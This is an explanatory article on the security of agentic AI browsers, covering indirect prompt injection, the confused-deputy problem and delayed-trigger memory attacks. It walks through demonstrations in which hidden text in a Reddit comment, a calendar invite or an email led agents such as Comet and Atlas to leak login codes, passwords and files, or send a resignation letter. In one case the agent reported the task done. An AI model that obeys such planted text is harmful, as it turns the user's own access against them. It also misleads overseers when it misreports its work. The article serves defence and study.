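# Security of AI web browsers: hidden instructions, delayed-trigger attacks and the limits of protection

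## What AI browsers do and what ordinary browsers protect

An agentic browser is a web browser, or a browser extension, whose built-in AI agent can read pages and act on them for the user. The user types a request in plain language, such as booking a trip or sorting an inbox, and the agent opens sites, clicks buttons and fills in forms until the task is done. Perplexity, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others have released such products since 2025.

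AI browsers have a security problem that older browsers did not have. Strangers write most of the web, and a language model can mistake text on a page for an instruction from its user. Researchers call this weakness indirect prompt injection. The damage depends on what the AI agent can reach, and for many people the browser gives access to nearly everything, including their email, bank accounts and employer's systems. Browser makers have worked since the 1990s to keep one website from interfering with another, but they designed those defences for a person who reads the page and decides what to do.

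### One task through the loop

An agent is a language model run in a loop. It observes, chooses an action, sees the result and continues. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which describes the model behind an early web agent named Operator, splits the loop into perception, reasoning and action. For example, a user might ask for a direct flight from Oslo to Lisbon on Friday 12 March for under €200.

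The software around the model first assembles an input from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, a list of available actions (typically navigate, click, type and scroll) and some rendering of the current page. The model replies with an action, such as opening an airline's site. It cannot carry out the action itself, so ordinary program code does this, then takes a new screenshot and sends it back to the model. Microsoft's *Computer use* describes this loop for developers. It repeats until the model stops requesting actions or the developer ends the run. The trip becomes a long series of small steps, such as typing "Oslo", opening the calendar and picking the twelfth, with a new screenshot after each. Operator also handed control back to the user for some steps, such as entering login details.

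AI browsers differ in how they pass a page to the model. Vardanyan (2025) compares the options in *Building Browser Agents*, after a year of running a commercial agent at FillApp, the company he founded. A screenshot resembles what the user sees, but the model then has to work out exactly where to click. When Vardanyan tried OpenAI's Atlas browser in October 2025, it sometimes spent several minutes failing to pick a day on a calendar whose cells were 24 pixels wide.

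Using the page's raw HTML avoids the aiming problem, but the code is very long. In Vardanyan's example, a single form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" takes more than 100 lines. The accessibility tree, a stripped-down outline of the page that browsers already maintain for screen readers, is more compact. It represents the same field in two short entries, each with a reference number, so the agent's action becomes "type this text into element 39". But the tree can leave out unlabelled buttons, or fail to show that a dialog box covers the rest of the page, so that the agent clicks on something behind it. Vardanyan ended up combining the tree with screenshots.

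This engineering choice also matters for security, because the page the model receives may differ from the page the user sees. HTML can contain comments and other text that never appears on the screen.

### The context window

The context window is the limited amount of text and images that a model can use to produce its next output. It holds the user's request, the airline's page, earlier screenshots and the model's notes on its reasoning. The model has no other record of the task. Microsoft tells developers to either link each new request to the previous response or resend the earlier items, including the reasoning.

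A long booking task can fill the context window, or clutter it so much that the model misses important details, so the software has to drop or condense older material. Vardanyan favours a compressed history over a full transcript. The designers of this part of the system also decide what the agent keeps from one step, or one day, to the next. Atlas, for example, had an optional feature called browser memories, which kept details from the sites a user visited and brought them into later conversations. Everything an agent carries over in this way is called persistent state, and attacks that take effect during a later task depend on it.

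The shared window also allows the model to confuse data with instructions. The user's request, "find me a flight under €200", and the airline's text, "fares exclude baggage", reach the model as parts of one sequence. Developers can label which text came from the user and which from the airline, but the labels only work if the model treats the two differently.

### From reading a page to acting in an account

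Agentic browsers differ enormously in how much power they give the agent, and it helps to separate three levels.

At the lowest level, the agent reads one page and writes a short summary. For example, a user with an airline's baggage rules open might ask what a second suitcase costs. If hostile text on the page misleads the model, the user gets a bad answer, which does no further harm unless the user acts on it.

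When an agent reads several tabs, private correspondence can end up in the same context window as text from sites the user has never visited. To compare fares, for example, the agent might read pages from three airlines and an email containing the dates of a conference. As long as the agent can only reply to the user, the private text has no obvious way to reach anyone else.

An agent that acts in logged-in accounts can pay with the card an airline has on file, cancel an existing booking or send an email in the user's name. Its mistakes have effects outside the browser, and some are hard to undo.

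A single product can combine these levels. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes a chat panel that opens beside a page in Chrome. The panel can explain a chart on the page, but it can also change filters there or fill out a form. Someone who asks only for a summary may therefore be using an agent that can also act, and the security risk depends on what the agent can do rather than on what the user requested.

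### Cookies and sessions

Websites use cookies to keep users logged in. A web server handles each page request separately, so it needs a way to link each request to a user who has already logged in. After the login, the server sends the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores and attaches to later requests to the same site. The period during which the server accepts that cookie is called a session, and it can last for weeks.

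Anyone who has the cookie, or who can send requests from the browser that stores it, can use the account without a password. When OpenAI wound down Atlas, it told users in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* to treat exported cookie and session files as sensitive data. An agent that works inside someone's everyday browser starts with access to all the sessions already open there.

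The alternative is to give the agent its own browser. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes one that runs on a remote computer and keeps its own cookies. It has no access to the user's open tabs, history, saved passwords or existing sign-ins. If the airline requires a login, the user types the password into a secure form whose contents the model cannot see. ChatGPT is designed to ask again before it confirms a booking or makes a payment. The older product described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* similarly captured no screenshots while the user was logging in, and it kept the cookies afterwards.

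Hiding the password from the agent keeps the password secret, but the agent can still use the account because it works in the logged-in session. In the cloud browser, that session also remains available for future tasks until it expires or the user clears it. A person who books a flight this way may leave their airline account open to the agent during an unrelated task the following week.

### Origins and the same-origin policy

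With a dozen sessions open at once, the browser has to prevent one site from taking another's data. Its main rule is the same-origin policy, which stops content from one origin from reading or changing content from another. An origin is the scheme, host name and port of a web address, which together identify a site for security purposes. The scheme is the part before the colon, usually http or https. The port is a number that identifies one service on the host, and if the address omits it, the browser assumes 443 for https and 80 for http. The rest of the address, such as the name of a particular page, is not part of the origin.

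Here are four addresses that one imaginary airline might run:

| Address | Scheme | Host name | Port |
|---|---|---|---|
| `https://air.example/flights` | https | air.example | 443 |
| `https://air.example:443/account` | https | air.example | 443 |
| `http://air.example/flights` | http | air.example | 80 |
| `https://pay.air.example/flights` | https | pay.air.example | 443 |

Only the https flights page and the account page share an origin. Including ":443" in the address makes no difference because it is the default port for https. The http version of the flights page has a different scheme and port, and the payment address has a different host name, so the browser treats each as a separate origin even though the same company owns them all.

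*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) explains the rule with a bank. If a user has a malicious site open in one tab and the bank in another, the malicious site cannot read or change the bank's page or access its cookies. The rule also applies within a single tab. Web pages often contain embedded frames, or iframes, which display pages from elsewhere. An airline's checkout page might hold a card form from a payment company and an advertisement from an ad network. The traveller sees one page, but the browser treats it as three origins. Unless the sites arrange to communicate, the advertisement cannot read the traveller's name and the airline's scripts cannot read the card number.

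The policy still lets a page link to another origin, display it in a frame (if the other site permits that) or submit a form to it, but the page's code normally cannot read the reply. Cookies follow a somewhat looser rule. The airline can set a login cookie that covers all its subdomains, so `pay.air.example` receives it too, although scripts at the two addresses still cannot read each other's pages.

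More important for agents, the same-origin policy restricts code from web pages but not the user, who can read a number in a bank's tab and type it into a shop's. An agent that sees the screen and controls the mouse can do the same, and once its context window contains text from two origins, the policy no longer separates them. Designers can restore some of the separation themselves. For example, OpenAI lets websites offer ready-made functions to the agent but does not support functions that come only from embedded content (*Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*). Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that products varied widely in how much of the separation they kept.

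### The products and how they differ

Anthropic released a tool for controlling a computer, including its browser, in October 2024, and OpenAI released Operator as a preview for its US Pro subscribers in January 2025. Perplexity then announced a whole browser, Comet, in July 2025, and OpenAI released its own, Atlas, on 21 October 2025, at first only for macOS. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the Atlas agent could not run code in the browser, download files or install extensions. Users could also run the agent logged out, without access to their accounts.

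Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven products in late January and early February 2026. In the most restrictive designs, the browser passes the agent limited information about the page in a fixed format. In the most permissive, the agent appears to operate the browser much as a person would. They cautioned most strongly about Anthropic's Claude for Chrome (also known as Claude in Chrome), because it is an extension and can insert its own JavaScript code into pages.

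| Product | Form | Power of the agent, early 2026 | Latest dated status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI) | Separate browser | High in agent mode | Shut down on 9 August 2026 |
| Comet (Perplexity) | Separate browser | High | On offer in September 2026 |
| Chrome with Gemini (Google) | Assistant inside Chrome | High | Expanding in December 2026 |
| Claude for Chrome (Anthropic) | Chrome extension | Highest | On offer in February 2026 |
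| Edge with Copilot (Microsoft) | Assistant inside Edge | Limited | On offer in February 2026 |
| Leo (Brave) | Assistant inside Brave | Limited | On offer in February 2026 |
| Firefox AI Mode (Mozilla) | Assistant inside Firefox, tested with Claude | Limited | On offer in February 2026 |

The restriction on the three limited products also makes them less useful. None of them would help much with the Lisbon trip beyond explaining the page the traveller had already found.

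OpenAI has since retired Atlas, less than ten months after launching it, and the company's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that the browser no longer receives updates. Its functions moved into ChatGPT, where users now choose whether the agent gets their existing browser sessions. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that the built-in browser keeps its own state, while the Chrome extension uses their existing profile, cookies and open tabs.

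Comet is still available, but it offers less than before. Perplexity now requires paid credits for its browser control, according to Cubbins (2026) in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*. In *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*, Chen (2026) reports a lawsuit over whether the setting that controls access to browsing history worked.

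Google, by contrast, has expanded access to auto browse, a feature that carries out multi-step tasks in Chrome. *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades* (Sood, 2026) describes its arrival on Android phones in the US in August 2026, with confirmation prompts before certain sensitive actions. On 4 December, *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026) reported that Google was extending the feature to a cheaper subscription in the US and India.

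The same abilities have spread to personal agents, which are not browsers from the user's point of view. Meta released Muse on 8 September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Muse Rival Arrives Half-Baked* (2026), and OpenAI announced Dots later that month, advertising travel arrangements among their uses. Each Dot has its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*, so it does not start with the sessions in its owner's browser. But it can open new ones. When OpenAI opened Dots to Plus subscribers on 2 December, Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that the Dots could now sign in to websites through a password manager.

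## Instructions hidden in web content

An agent that can open a mailbox or pay with a stored card is useful to anyone who can get it to follow their instructions. The easiest way to try is to write something on a web page that the agent will read, which an airline, an advertiser or a stranger leaving a comment can all do.

### What counts as indirect prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, an agent reads content such as a page or email and treats text placed in it as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter whose software asks a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve the application. The candidate needs no access to the recruiter's system, because the system feeds the line to the model.

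Hiding instructions in web content is an older idea than AI browsers. Until early 2023, researchers mostly assumed that a chatbot's attacker would be the person typing to it. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a model that looks things up also takes in text from strangers. One of the systems they tested was Bing Chat, which Microsoft had put in a sidebar of its Edge browser. If the user switched the feature on, the sidebar could read the open page, and instructions on that page affected the chatbot even when the user could not see them.

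NIST (2025), the US standards institute, attributes the weakness to the mixing of data and instructions in the model's input. It groups the possible damage into loss of availability, integrity and privacy. If an agent is helping someone book a flight, for example, a malicious instruction on a travel site might keep it busy with a pointless task, make it recommend a worse fare, or get it to reveal what it had read in the traveller's email.

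Under this definition, "hidden instructions" can be in plain view, and they can be harmless. Google found site owners who had added a line to get AI assistants to include useful context in their summaries. The instructions can also take effect later, since an agent may store the text in its memory and act on it during another task. The definition does require the agent to follow the instructions. Text that a model reads and ignores is only an attempted injection, and developers now train models to ignore such text, with partial success. Counts of injections on the web therefore measure attempts.

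### How it differs from similar attacks

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. A customer might type a message into a shop's chatbot to make it reveal its developer's confidential instructions. In indirect prompt injection, as NIST notes, the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim. In a borderline case that Greshake and colleagues describe, a website slips an instruction into text that a visitor copies and pastes into ChatGPT. They count this as indirect injection because someone else wrote the instruction, even though the user entered it.

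Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that people also confuse it with jailbreaking. His definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, separate the two by target. Jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection attacks an application that joins untrusted text to its developer's trusted instructions. Someone who invents a fictional scenario to get a model to explain how to make a poison is jailbreaking it, without any text from a third party. A web page that gets an agent to forward the user's latest invoice contains a prompt injection, which may not trigger any safety filter because forwarding an invoice is an ordinary task. An attacker can also combine the two by putting a jailbreak in the injected text.

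Phishing works by impersonation and, unlike an injection, does not give the agent a new task. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) recounts a test in which researchers sent Comet to a fake Walmart shop to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs, Comet paid with the stored card without checking with the user first, and the order went through in seconds. The page needed no instructions to the agent, only a convincing shop front, because the user had already requested the purchase.

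Cross-site scripting puts an attacker's code into somebody else's page. If a blog let visitors post raw code in its comments, a hostile comment could run as part of the blog and read whatever the blog's own scripts can read. Websites prevent this by sanitising comments, which means removing or disabling anything a browser would execute. Iqbal points out that sanitising does not stop a prompt injection, because the instructions to the AI agent are ordinary sentences, which a sanitiser leaves in place.

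In cross-site request forgery, a hostile page makes the browser send a request to another site, such as a bank. The browser attaches the user's login cookie, so the bank's server accepts the request as the user's own. A comparable flaw was found in Claude for Chrome in July 2026. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Manifold Security found that any other browser extension could fake a user's click to start one of nine built-in tasks, which could expose the user's Gmail and calendar. The attack relied on the fake click and needed no hostile text. Checking whether the click was real would have stopped it, but developers have no equally simple way to check whether a paragraph of English is meant to instruct the agent.

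### The confused deputy

Request forgery and prompt injection both exploit a program that has more authority than the attacker. The attacker induces the program to use its legitimate authority for them. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy.

The name comes from *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 article in which Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Customers could name a file for the compiler to write debugging notes in. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The company kept its billing records in the same directory. One customer, who had no permission to change the billing file, named it as the file for the debugging notes, and the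 compiler used its own permission to overwrite the bills.

According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and could not specify which it was using for a particular file. Checking for the name of the billing file would not have helped much, since the directory contained other sensitive files and would gain more. Hardy preferred to give the program capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and authorise the program to write to it. A customer who wanted debugging notes would have to supply a capability for the output file, and no customer had one for the billing file.

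In an agentic browser, the user's logged-in sessions take the place of the compiler's permission. Iqbal gives the example of a web page element that cannot send a request to another site itself, but whose text can lead an agent to send one with the user's authority.

Hardy's compiler read its input correctly, since the customer supplied a file name where one was expected, and the fault was in the permissions. A browser agent can also have badly designed permissions, but unlike the compiler, it can misidentify whose request it is carrying out.

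David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that developers can eliminate this second kind of confusion. Many developers hope to treat it like SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form on a website. Parameterised queries prevent that attack because the developer fixes the command in advance and the database treats anything the visitor types as a value, never as a command. A language model has no equivalent way to separate instructions from data, because it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text it has received, whoever wrote it.

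For this reason, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection. Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, takes a similar view in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*. But this argument concerns the model, and ordinary code around the model can still restrict what a confused agent can do. David C recommends that designers concentrate on such restrictions.

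### Demonstrations against real browsers

#### Brave's findings, August and October 2025

Artem Chaikin, a security engineer at Brave, found a way to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser in July 2025, the month it launched. Brave makes a competing browser and was developing its own agent. Chaikin and Sahib published the finding that August in *Agentic Browser Security*.

In one demonstration, a user of Perplexity's Comet browser opened a Reddit post and clicked a button to summarise the page. One comment contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader chooses to reveal it. Comet followed the instructions. It opened the user's Perplexity account page, copied the email address and had Perplexity send a one-time login code to it. It then read the code in Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and posted the address and the code as a reply to the comment. Whoever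 wrote the comment could then take over the user's Perplexity account.

The user clicked once to ask for a summary and did nothing else. The same-origin policy gave no protection because the agent read Gmail through the user's own session, not through a script from Reddit. Chaikin and Sahib blamed Comet for passing part of the page to the model without distinguishing it from the user's request. They also doubted that a browser needs to be able to open an email account to summarize a Reddit discussion.

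Chaikin reported the problem to Perplexity on 25 July, and the company had a first fix in place two days later, but a retest on 28 July found it incomplete. By 13 August the vulnerability appeared to be fixed, and Brave disclosed it publicly a week later. Brave later added a note that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack and that Brave had reported it again. The work may have had more effect outside Perplexity. According to *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, on Sahib's personal website, OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas, which came out two months after the disclosure.

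Chaikin and Sahib published the second disclosure, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, on 21 October. The attack hid commands on a web page in text so faint that a person would probably overlook it. When a user took a screenshot of the page and asked Comet a question about it, Comet extracted the words from the image, treated them as commands and used its browser tools to carry them out. Chaikin and Sahib suspected that Comet used ordinary text recognition but could not confirm it because Comet's code is not public. A filter that inspects the text of a page can miss words that reach the model as part of an image. Brave had told Perplexity about the problem on 1 October, and Brave's published timeline contains no reply.

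The same post covers Fellou, a smaller AI browser that had some resistance to hidden instructions but followed visible ones. The user only had to ask the agent to visit a page, not summarize it, because Fellou sent the page's content to its model along with the request. Brave reported this in August and again lists no reply from the company.

#### Zenity's calendar invitation, 2026

In March 2026, Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, published attacks that affected much more of the user's life. Its announcement, Zenity (2026), referred to vulnerabilities in Comet "and other agentic browsers", though the attacks it described in detail were on Comet.

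The user receives a meeting invitation and asks Comet to deal with it. The invitation looks normal at the top, but its description contains further text that few people would scroll down to read. In one demonstration, Comet searched the files on the user's computer, opened sensitive ones and sent their contents to an outside server, all in under a minute. Zenity Labs noted in a post on the local-file attack that Comet produced internal safety warnings during the run, but the data had left the computer by the time it detected a problem.

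Another demonstration, Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, targeted the password manager 1Password, which Perplexity had integrated into Comet in September 2025. Comet opened the user's vault on the 1Password website, displayed a stored password and sent it to the attacker. In a longer version, it changed the password of the 1Password account itself and collected the Secret Key, a code that 1Password requires to log in on a new device. The attacker then had everything needed to take over the account, while Comet reported to the user that the task was done.

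Zenity Labs calls this a zero-click attack, meaning that the user does nothing after asking for help with the meeting. The attack did require the 1Password extension to be unlocked. In the configuration Zenity Labs tested, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default and signed the browser in to the vault automatically. Multi-factor authentication would have prevented the attacker from taking over the account, but not from obtaining individual passwords. Hall and Sen (2026), in *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, add that the extension fills in a login only on the site it belongs to and cannot export a whole vault at once.

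The two vendors disagreed about whose problem it was. 1Password concluded in November 2025 that its product had no vulnerability. Hall and Sen, writing for the company, describe an "ecosystem-level risk" that arises when an agent acts on untrusted content with its user's permissions, and stress that the attack bypassed none of 1Password's own controls. That is accurate, but the same was true of Tymshare's operating system. 1Password still added a setting on 30 January 2026 that turns off automatic sign-in, and it offered users a confirmation prompt before the extension fills in a login.

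Perplexity acknowledged a vulnerability in Comet and blocked the agent's access to local files in the program's code, so the block does not depend on the model's decisions. The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that Zenity found a way around the first version of this block and that Perplexity shipped a second fix in February 2026. To protect the password vault, the company improved its detection of injected text and made the agent ask for confirmation more often. It also let users list sites where the agent may not operate.

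Zenity Labs considered the site list the strongest of the vault protections because it works regardless of what the agent has read, but only the file block is on by default. Users have to fill in Comet's site list and change 1Password's settings themselves, so anyone who had installed both products without changing anything still had automatic sign-in when Zenity published. In CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities*, Stav Cohen, the researcher behind the work, says that access to sensitive resources in browsers used to require an explicit action by the user and now depends on how the agent interprets what the user meant.

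#### LayerX's test of six products, June 2026

The security firm LayerX got six agentic browsers and extensions, including Atlas, Comet and Anthropic's Claude extension, to send a user's login credentials to an attacker. According to LayerX, as reported in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026), OpenAI fixed the problem, Anthropic's patch failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not respond.

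### What people have found on the live web

Researchers carried out all these demonstrations, most of them at companies that sell security products or a rival browser. The demonstrations prove that particular versions were vulnerable, but a video of a successful attack doesn't show how many attempts failed or whether any criminal has tried the same attack. Two studies from 2026 looked for injections that strangers had put on real websites.

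Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published its results in March 2026. It relied on the company's own monitoring data and described 12 cases. It gave the attackers' aims as percentages without a total count, so its figures don't show how common the attempts were.

| Aim of the injected text | Share in Unit 42's telemetry |
|---|---|
| Make the AI produce irrelevant output | 28.6% |
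| Destroy data | 14.2% |
| Get past an AI content moderator | 9.5% |
| Keep AI tools from using the page | 8.1% |
| Push a site up in AI recommendations | 8.1% |
| Trigger a purchase or payment | 6.2% |
| Other | 24.8% |

Unit 42's chart gives 5.5% for content moderation, while its text gives 9.5%. The shares add up to roughly 100% only with 9.5%.

Many of the instructions hidden in web pages are mischief. One blogger's page tells any AI that reads it to print the same word millions of times. A personal website tells automated recruiters to rate its owner as extremely qualified, and a spa in Costa Rica asks for glowing reviews. Other instructions are plainly criminal. One tells an agent to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, and another tells agents to buy a pair of running shoes.

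The most elaborate case was a scam advertisement for "military glasses", which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025. The scammers apparently expected an AI system to review the advertisement before publication, and they put 24 separate attempts to get it approved on a single page. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such a trick working against an ad checker in actual use.

Most of the attackers made little effort. About 38% of the injections were in plain view, and 85% relied on persuasion, such as claiming special authority, rather than technical disguises. Three quarters of the pages contained only one injection.

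Google's study, published in April 2026, used Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. The team first searched for phrases typical of known injections. This produced many false alarms, because most pages that contain such phrases are articles and teaching material about prompt injection. The team then used Google's Gemini model to check whether each suspicious passage fitted the page around it, and people reviewed the results.

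The rest were mostly pranks, search-engine tricks and attempts to keep AI agents away. One site directed agents to a page that never finishes loading. Google found only a small number of injections that aimed to steal data, and the example it published was evidently a website owner's experiment. It also found commands to delete all the files on a user's machine, but thought them unlikely to succeed. Unit 42 rates attempts to destroy data as critical, its highest severity level. The two assessments are compatible because Unit 42 rates how much harm an attack would do if an agent obeyed, while Google was considering whether an agent would obey.

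The malicious category in Google's study grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the rise could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. This evidence supports a milder claim than the one in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which described the open web as slowly filling up with traps for AI agents. The article covered both Google's study and one that the security company Forcepoint released the same week.

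Both studies therefore found far less than the demonstrations had shown to be possible. Neither documents a case in which text on a live page made someone's agent pay, delete or leak anything. This is probably partly because the injections on live websites took less effort. Most were generic, whereas Zenity's researchers extracted Comet's internal instructions and tailored their text to that product before attacking the password vault. Google saw no significant use of the data-theft methods that researchers had already published in 2025.

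Google expects this to change. Until recently, attackers had less to gain because a hijacked AI system often could not carry out a malicious action reliably. Agents are now capable enough to be worth attacking, and criminals can use their own agents to prepare attacks more cheaply.

The searches may also have missed the more dangerous attempts. Google looked for familiar phrases, so it could overlook unusual ones, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. Both studies covered only web pages, so neither could have found an attack like Zenity's. An attacker who wanted one company's passwords would have little reason to post instructions on a public website when an email or calendar invitation goes straight to the target.

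## Attacks that wait: what makes an injection a time bomb

People who write about AI browsers use "time bomb" in two senses. The broader sense comes from journalism. In late October 2025, shortly after OpenAI launched Atlas and Microsoft launched Copilot Mode for Edge, The Verge warned of a "cybersecurity time bomb", according to Macao News' *New AI-powered browsers create ‘cybersecurity time bomb,’ experts say*. The phrase referred to the products' risks in general, including data theft and malware. TidBITS's *Be Cautious with Agentic Web Browsers* (2025) quotes a passage by The Verge's Robert Hart that lists several unrelated flaws in Atlas and Comet.

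In the narrow sense, a time bomb is a prompt injection that does no harm when the agent reads it and takes effect in a later step, task or session. This kind of delayed-trigger attack has a planting stage, in which the agent or its software retains hostile content, and a triggering stage, in which an ordinary request activates it. When Comet leaked a login code because of a Reddit comment, the whole attack happened within one request for a summary. In a delayed-trigger attack, the user would have received a normal summary, and the harm would have come later, while the agent was working on something else.

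### A formal definition

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, define the pattern mathematically and call it a sleeper attack. They divide an agent's work into interactions, numbered by *t*. One interaction is everything the agent does in response to one user request. When it ends, the software updates what the agent will carry forward:

*s*(*t*+1) = *f*(*s*(*t*), *h*(*t*))

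- *s*(*t*) is the agent's persistent state during interaction *t*, such as its conversation history, memory and saved skills.
- *h*(*t*) is the record of that interaction. It contains the user's request, the persistent state, every action the agent took and everything it observed in return, including the text of web pages.
- *f* is the update procedure, which determines what to keep. It might append a transcript to a file, or it might have a model write a short note.
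- *s*(*t*+1) is the state that the next interaction inherits.

They also define a harm indicator, *U*, where *U*(*h*(*t*)) equals 1 if the attacker achieves their objective during interaction *t* and 0 otherwise. In an ordinary injection, *U* equals 1 in the same interaction where the agent reads the hostile text. In a sleeper attack, *U*(*h*(*t*)) = 0 when the hostile content is planted, the content passes through *f* into the state, and *U*(*h*(*t*+*k*)) = 1 *k* requests later.

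In one example, a web page plants an instruction about future emails. When the user later asks the agent to send an email, the agent also discloses to the attacker the user's balance on Venmo, a payment app. If the agent read the page during the first request and the user asked for the email in the fourth, *U* is 0 for the first three interactions and 1 for the fourth, so *k* is 3.

The attacker changes the state only indirectly, by supplying something for the agent to observe, which *f* then processes as its developers intended. *U* tracks the attacker's final objective, so it can be 0 even after something has gone wrong. In the Venmo example, the memory contains a hostile instruction after the first request, but no money or information has been sent.

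The variable *k* counts requests rather than time, so two messages a minute apart are enough. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter condition, requiring the content to outlast the session and take effect in a new one. This excludes an instruction that waits for the next message in the same chat.

### Where hostile content can wait

In a delayed-trigger attack, the model can act on the planted content only if the system stores that content, the content survives until a suitable request arrives, and the request brings it back into the context window.

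An attack can meet the first condition even if the agent doesn't obey the instruction, because the agent only has to retain it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites research that found four routes into memory. The agent may explicitly request to save something, or the developer's standing instructions may tell it to save whatever looks useful. The software may also condense a long history to free up space, or turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. *Bad Memory* (2026) reports that models that refused a malicious instruction sometimes still left it in memory, where a later session or a weaker model could find it.

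An injection can also survive without its original wording. A summary may drop the phrase that would have made a person suspicious but keep the web address or rule the attacker cares about.

How the content comes back depends on where it has been waiting.

| Place | What brings the content back | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Web page or inbox | The agent opens the page or email | Someone deletes the page or email |
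| Session history | The next request in the same conversation | A new conversation, or loss of older messages |
| Long-term memory | Automatic loading, or a search that matches the request | Deleting the memory entry |
| Saved skill | A task that the skill covers | Deleting or correcting the skill |
| Scheduled task | The clock | Cancelling the task |

A skill is a written procedure that an agent saves for reuse, such as the steps for filling in an airline's booking form. Li and colleagues point out that skills can be harder to inspect than transcripts because they are more abstract. Someone who checks a transcript can see the sentence that came from a hostile page, but a skill may contain only one extra step among many sensible ones.

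*After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines a type of personal agent whose software adds a memory file to the developer's standing instructions at the start of every session. Once saved there, a sentence from a stranger's email can move from the least trusted part of the model's input to the most trusted. The software also wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default and tells it to carry out the tasks in a second file, which the agent can edit. If an email gets the agent to add a task to that file, the task runs repeatedly, including while the user is asleep.

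Waiting is also risky for the attacker. The software may discard the content, the memory search may fail to find it, or the user may never make the kind of request that triggers the attack. An attacker who can succeed at once often has no reason to wait. Delay is useful when the agent does not yet have access to the target, or when a safeguard applies only while the agent is reading untrusted text.

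### The resignation email: delayed trigger or delayed reading?

Web pages and inboxes differ from the other places in the table because the content waits outside the agent. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which OpenAI's automated attacker, a model trained to find injections, devised an email with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The email sat in the inbox until the user asked Atlas to write an out-of-office reply. Atlas opened the latest unread email, treated its text as authoritative and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply. Zenity Labs notes that Atlas detected the attempt after OpenAI's security update.

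To the user, this looks like a time bomb because the attacker acted earlier, nothing happened for a while, and the damage came during an unrelated task. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) supports that reading. It compares prompt injections to malware that works in stages, and its persistence stage includes content that lies dormant in an outside store until an application retrieves it.

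Under Li and colleagues' definition, however, the resignation email is an ordinary injection. The agent had not read the email before the user asked for the out-of-office reply, so no earlier interaction could have put it into the persistent state. The email first appears in the record of the same interaction in which *U* equals 1, so the harm immediately followed the reading.

The narrow definition of a time bomb, an injection that an agent reads and acts on later, is more useful for defence. Every injection on a public web page waits for an agent to read it, so a definition that required only waiting would include all the injections that Google and Unit 42 found. The delay between reading and acting also affects what a filter can detect. When Atlas wrote the resignation letter, it had just read the hostile email, so a filter could have examined it. If Atlas had read the email on Monday,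 kept its instruction in memory and resigned on Thursday, a filter that examined only what Atlas read on Thursday would have found nothing.

The broader reading still has some value for someone investigating the incident. They need to know both when the email arrived and when the agent opened it, because the sender may have targeted other people in the meantime.

### Persistence and separation

*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) classifies delayed attacks by where the content persists and how far the harmful action is from the point of entry. The paper studies OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, two programs that run continuously on their owner's computer and combine messaging, memory, skills and scheduling. Each attack gets a code from each half of the table below.

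| Code | Where the content is when it fires | Code | Separation between planting and firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Context window of the same session | C0 | Same channel and same session |
| M2 | Long-term memory | C1 | Same channel, later session |
| M3 | A skill that the agent wrote | C2 | Different channel |
| M4 | A file | C3 | Different person, such as one of the owner's contacts |
| M5 | A scheduled job or outside trigger | C4 | Different program, outside the agent |

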